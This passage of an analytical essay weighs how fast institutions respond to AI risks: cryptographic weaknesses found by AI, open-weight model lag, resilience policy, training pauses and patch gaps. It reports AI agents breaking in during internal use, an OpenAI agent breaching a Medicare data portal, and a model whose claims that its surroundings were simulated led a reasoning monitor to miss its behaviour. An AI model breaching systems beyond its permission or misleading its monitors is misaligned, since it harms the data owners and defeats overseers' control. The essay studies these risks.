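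The danger in this case arrived before adoption, but so far the response has also come before any known harm. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. A report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) says that Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies, including the two that made the discoveries, urged everyone else to do the same "as soon as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

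The response could start quickly because mathematicians had already designed a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, to withstand a different threat, quantum computers. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If AI had exposed the same weaknesses fifteen years earlier, there would have been no finished standard to switch to.

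The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and switching to new cryptography can't protect messages they have already copied. The new standards may also need replacing eventually. In the same week, according to Otto, Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. It is therefore valuable to design systems so that their owners can easily replace the cryptography.

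AI can also find a weakness before anyone depends on a technology. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The attack affected no working system, so people could change their plans with little disruption. Such testing partly resolves Collingridge's dilemma, at least for faults that mathematics can reveal.

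### How long restricted access buys time

A company can keep its strongest model private, but other developers may soon match it. Those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, matter most here. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it.

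Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

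The delay before open-weight models catch up seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months. In July 2026, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's newer tests, Kimi, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. That gap of about five months fits AISI's estimate.

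These figures start from a model's public release, so they understate how long a company can keep an unreleased capability to itself. If the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses are three months ahead of the best public ones, a comparable open-weight model would appear about six months after the discovery based on the overall gap, or nine or ten months after it based on Epoch AI's cybersecurity gap. Either date would probably fall in 2027, around when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography, but well before the 2030 federal deadline.

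A model with the same test scores might not make the same discovery, which could also take expert guidance and a lot of computing power. But two companies found weaknesses independently, and anyone who looks now knows there is something to find. For harms of this kind, the months until a hostile user gets the capability are a better measure of the time available than the years until most people adopt AI.

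### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long. The knowledge to build it is already widespread, and training costs keep falling. They also think restricting access creates new dangers. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a single flaw in that model affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

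Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which includes preparing for harms as well as recovering from them. Governments could pay for research on risks, require companies to report incidents, build early warning systems and help software developers defend themselves with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be like. They also favour making powerful models widely available, including through open-weight releases, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

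This policy depends less on the deployment premise than their forecast does. Their list of shocks to prepare for includes the theft of a company's model and a sudden jump in what attackers can do, and either could happen before AI is widely adopted. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and saying that it "must become central".

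The open-weight gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions don't last, but a few months of restriction can still be useful. In the cryptography case, the companies kept their methods secret while other people strengthened their defences. Secrecy without the new standards would only have postponed the problem. If the companies had published immediately, everyone else would have had to rush to replace their cryptography before attackers could use the methods. Limiting access and building resilience each made the other more useful in this case, although Narayanan and Kapoor present them as rival approaches.

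### How quickly institutions respond

Resilience takes time to build, and some of the responses so far have been slower than the spread of capabilities to open-weight models.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| US government access to a new model before its release | Up to 30 days |
| Best open-weight model's overall lag behind public closed models | About 3 months |
| Australian government learns that an AI agent breached a Medicare portal | About 3 months |
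| Open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Anthropic finds its January 2026 incident | About 7 months |
| US federal agencies complete the move to post-quantum cryptography | Up to 4 years from now |
| Governments agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years |

Even finding out about an incident can take months. The fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. The company had kept full records, but its first search missed them. Outsiders depend on companies to tell them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely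 unacceptable". Even a capable government can't begin to respond during such a delay.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That may be enough time to test for known dangers. But by the release date, a company may have been running the model internally for months, and the break-ins happened during internal use.

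International rules take far longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two more years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs also came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but that was a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so neither their work nor international law offers much reassurance about it yet.

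The slow cases may not be typical, because rivals have strong reasons to block limits on their weapons. The cryptographic response shows that governments and companies can act within months when they agree on the danger and already have a remedy.

### Deliberate delays

If institutions can't respond faster, developers could slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more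 than a few months apart.

Delaying the training run probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the median postponement is only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

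Amodei has also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop AI from advancing its own development faster than people can check the results. The forecasts below assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
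|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*Median estimates from Lifland.*

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence because both rely on the same model of how AI accelerates research, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

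The training delay could also prevent a theft by giving Anthropic six weeks to work on security, even if it barely postpones dangerous capabilities. Whether it does depends on what the company gets done in that time, which outsiders can't yet judge. But six weeks is short compared with the seven months Anthropic took to find one of its own incidents.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Both think the current pace is too dangerous. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful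 AI safely, and adoption data cannot settle that.

A legal waiting period would be a kind of staged rollout inside the company. Amodei would let a government agency extend it substantially, making it somewhat like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

### Whether AI can speed up detection and repair

People may respond to AI harms faster than past lags suggest, because AI can help them respond. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found more potential security problems. If developers made models useless for such work, defenders would lose this help, but determined attackers would train their own models.

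Anthropic's investigation is an example of faster detection. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those, a job no team of people could have done in a few weeks. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

AI monitors can also share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

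Finding software weaknesses faster makes people safer only if users also install the fixes faster. After a weakness is found, somebody has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

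In October 2026, a wave of serious vulnerabilities tested how fast people could fix software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) cites a report that security teams were under strain. He takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were joining the effort to fix the internet. He expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Software has a limited stock of old flaws, so a burst of discoveries could leave it safer in the end, but the period before the fixes reach everybody is dangerous.

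Two months earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they were especially worried about hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. Some signatories sell AI or security products and could gain from the alarm, but Lee's experiment suggests the danger is real.

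Narayanan and Kapoor argue that obstacles such as retraining and regulation delay AI adoption in organisations. The same obstacles slow a hospital that needs to adopt AI-assisted defences or replace old equipment, while a criminal group faces almost none of them. Slow diffusion protected families who waited for safer wiring, but here it leaves defenders further behind attackers.

The disadvantage will depend on who controls the software. The maker of a browser can send an update to most of its users within days, and a cloud provider can protect thousands of customers by changing its own systems. A water company with twenty-year-old pumps may have to replace the equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the balance between attack and defence separately in each field. For cybersecurity, one useful measure would be the time between the discovery of a weakness and nearly everyone installing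 the fix. Where that time is longer than the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, limiting access to the strongest models will not give defenders enough time.
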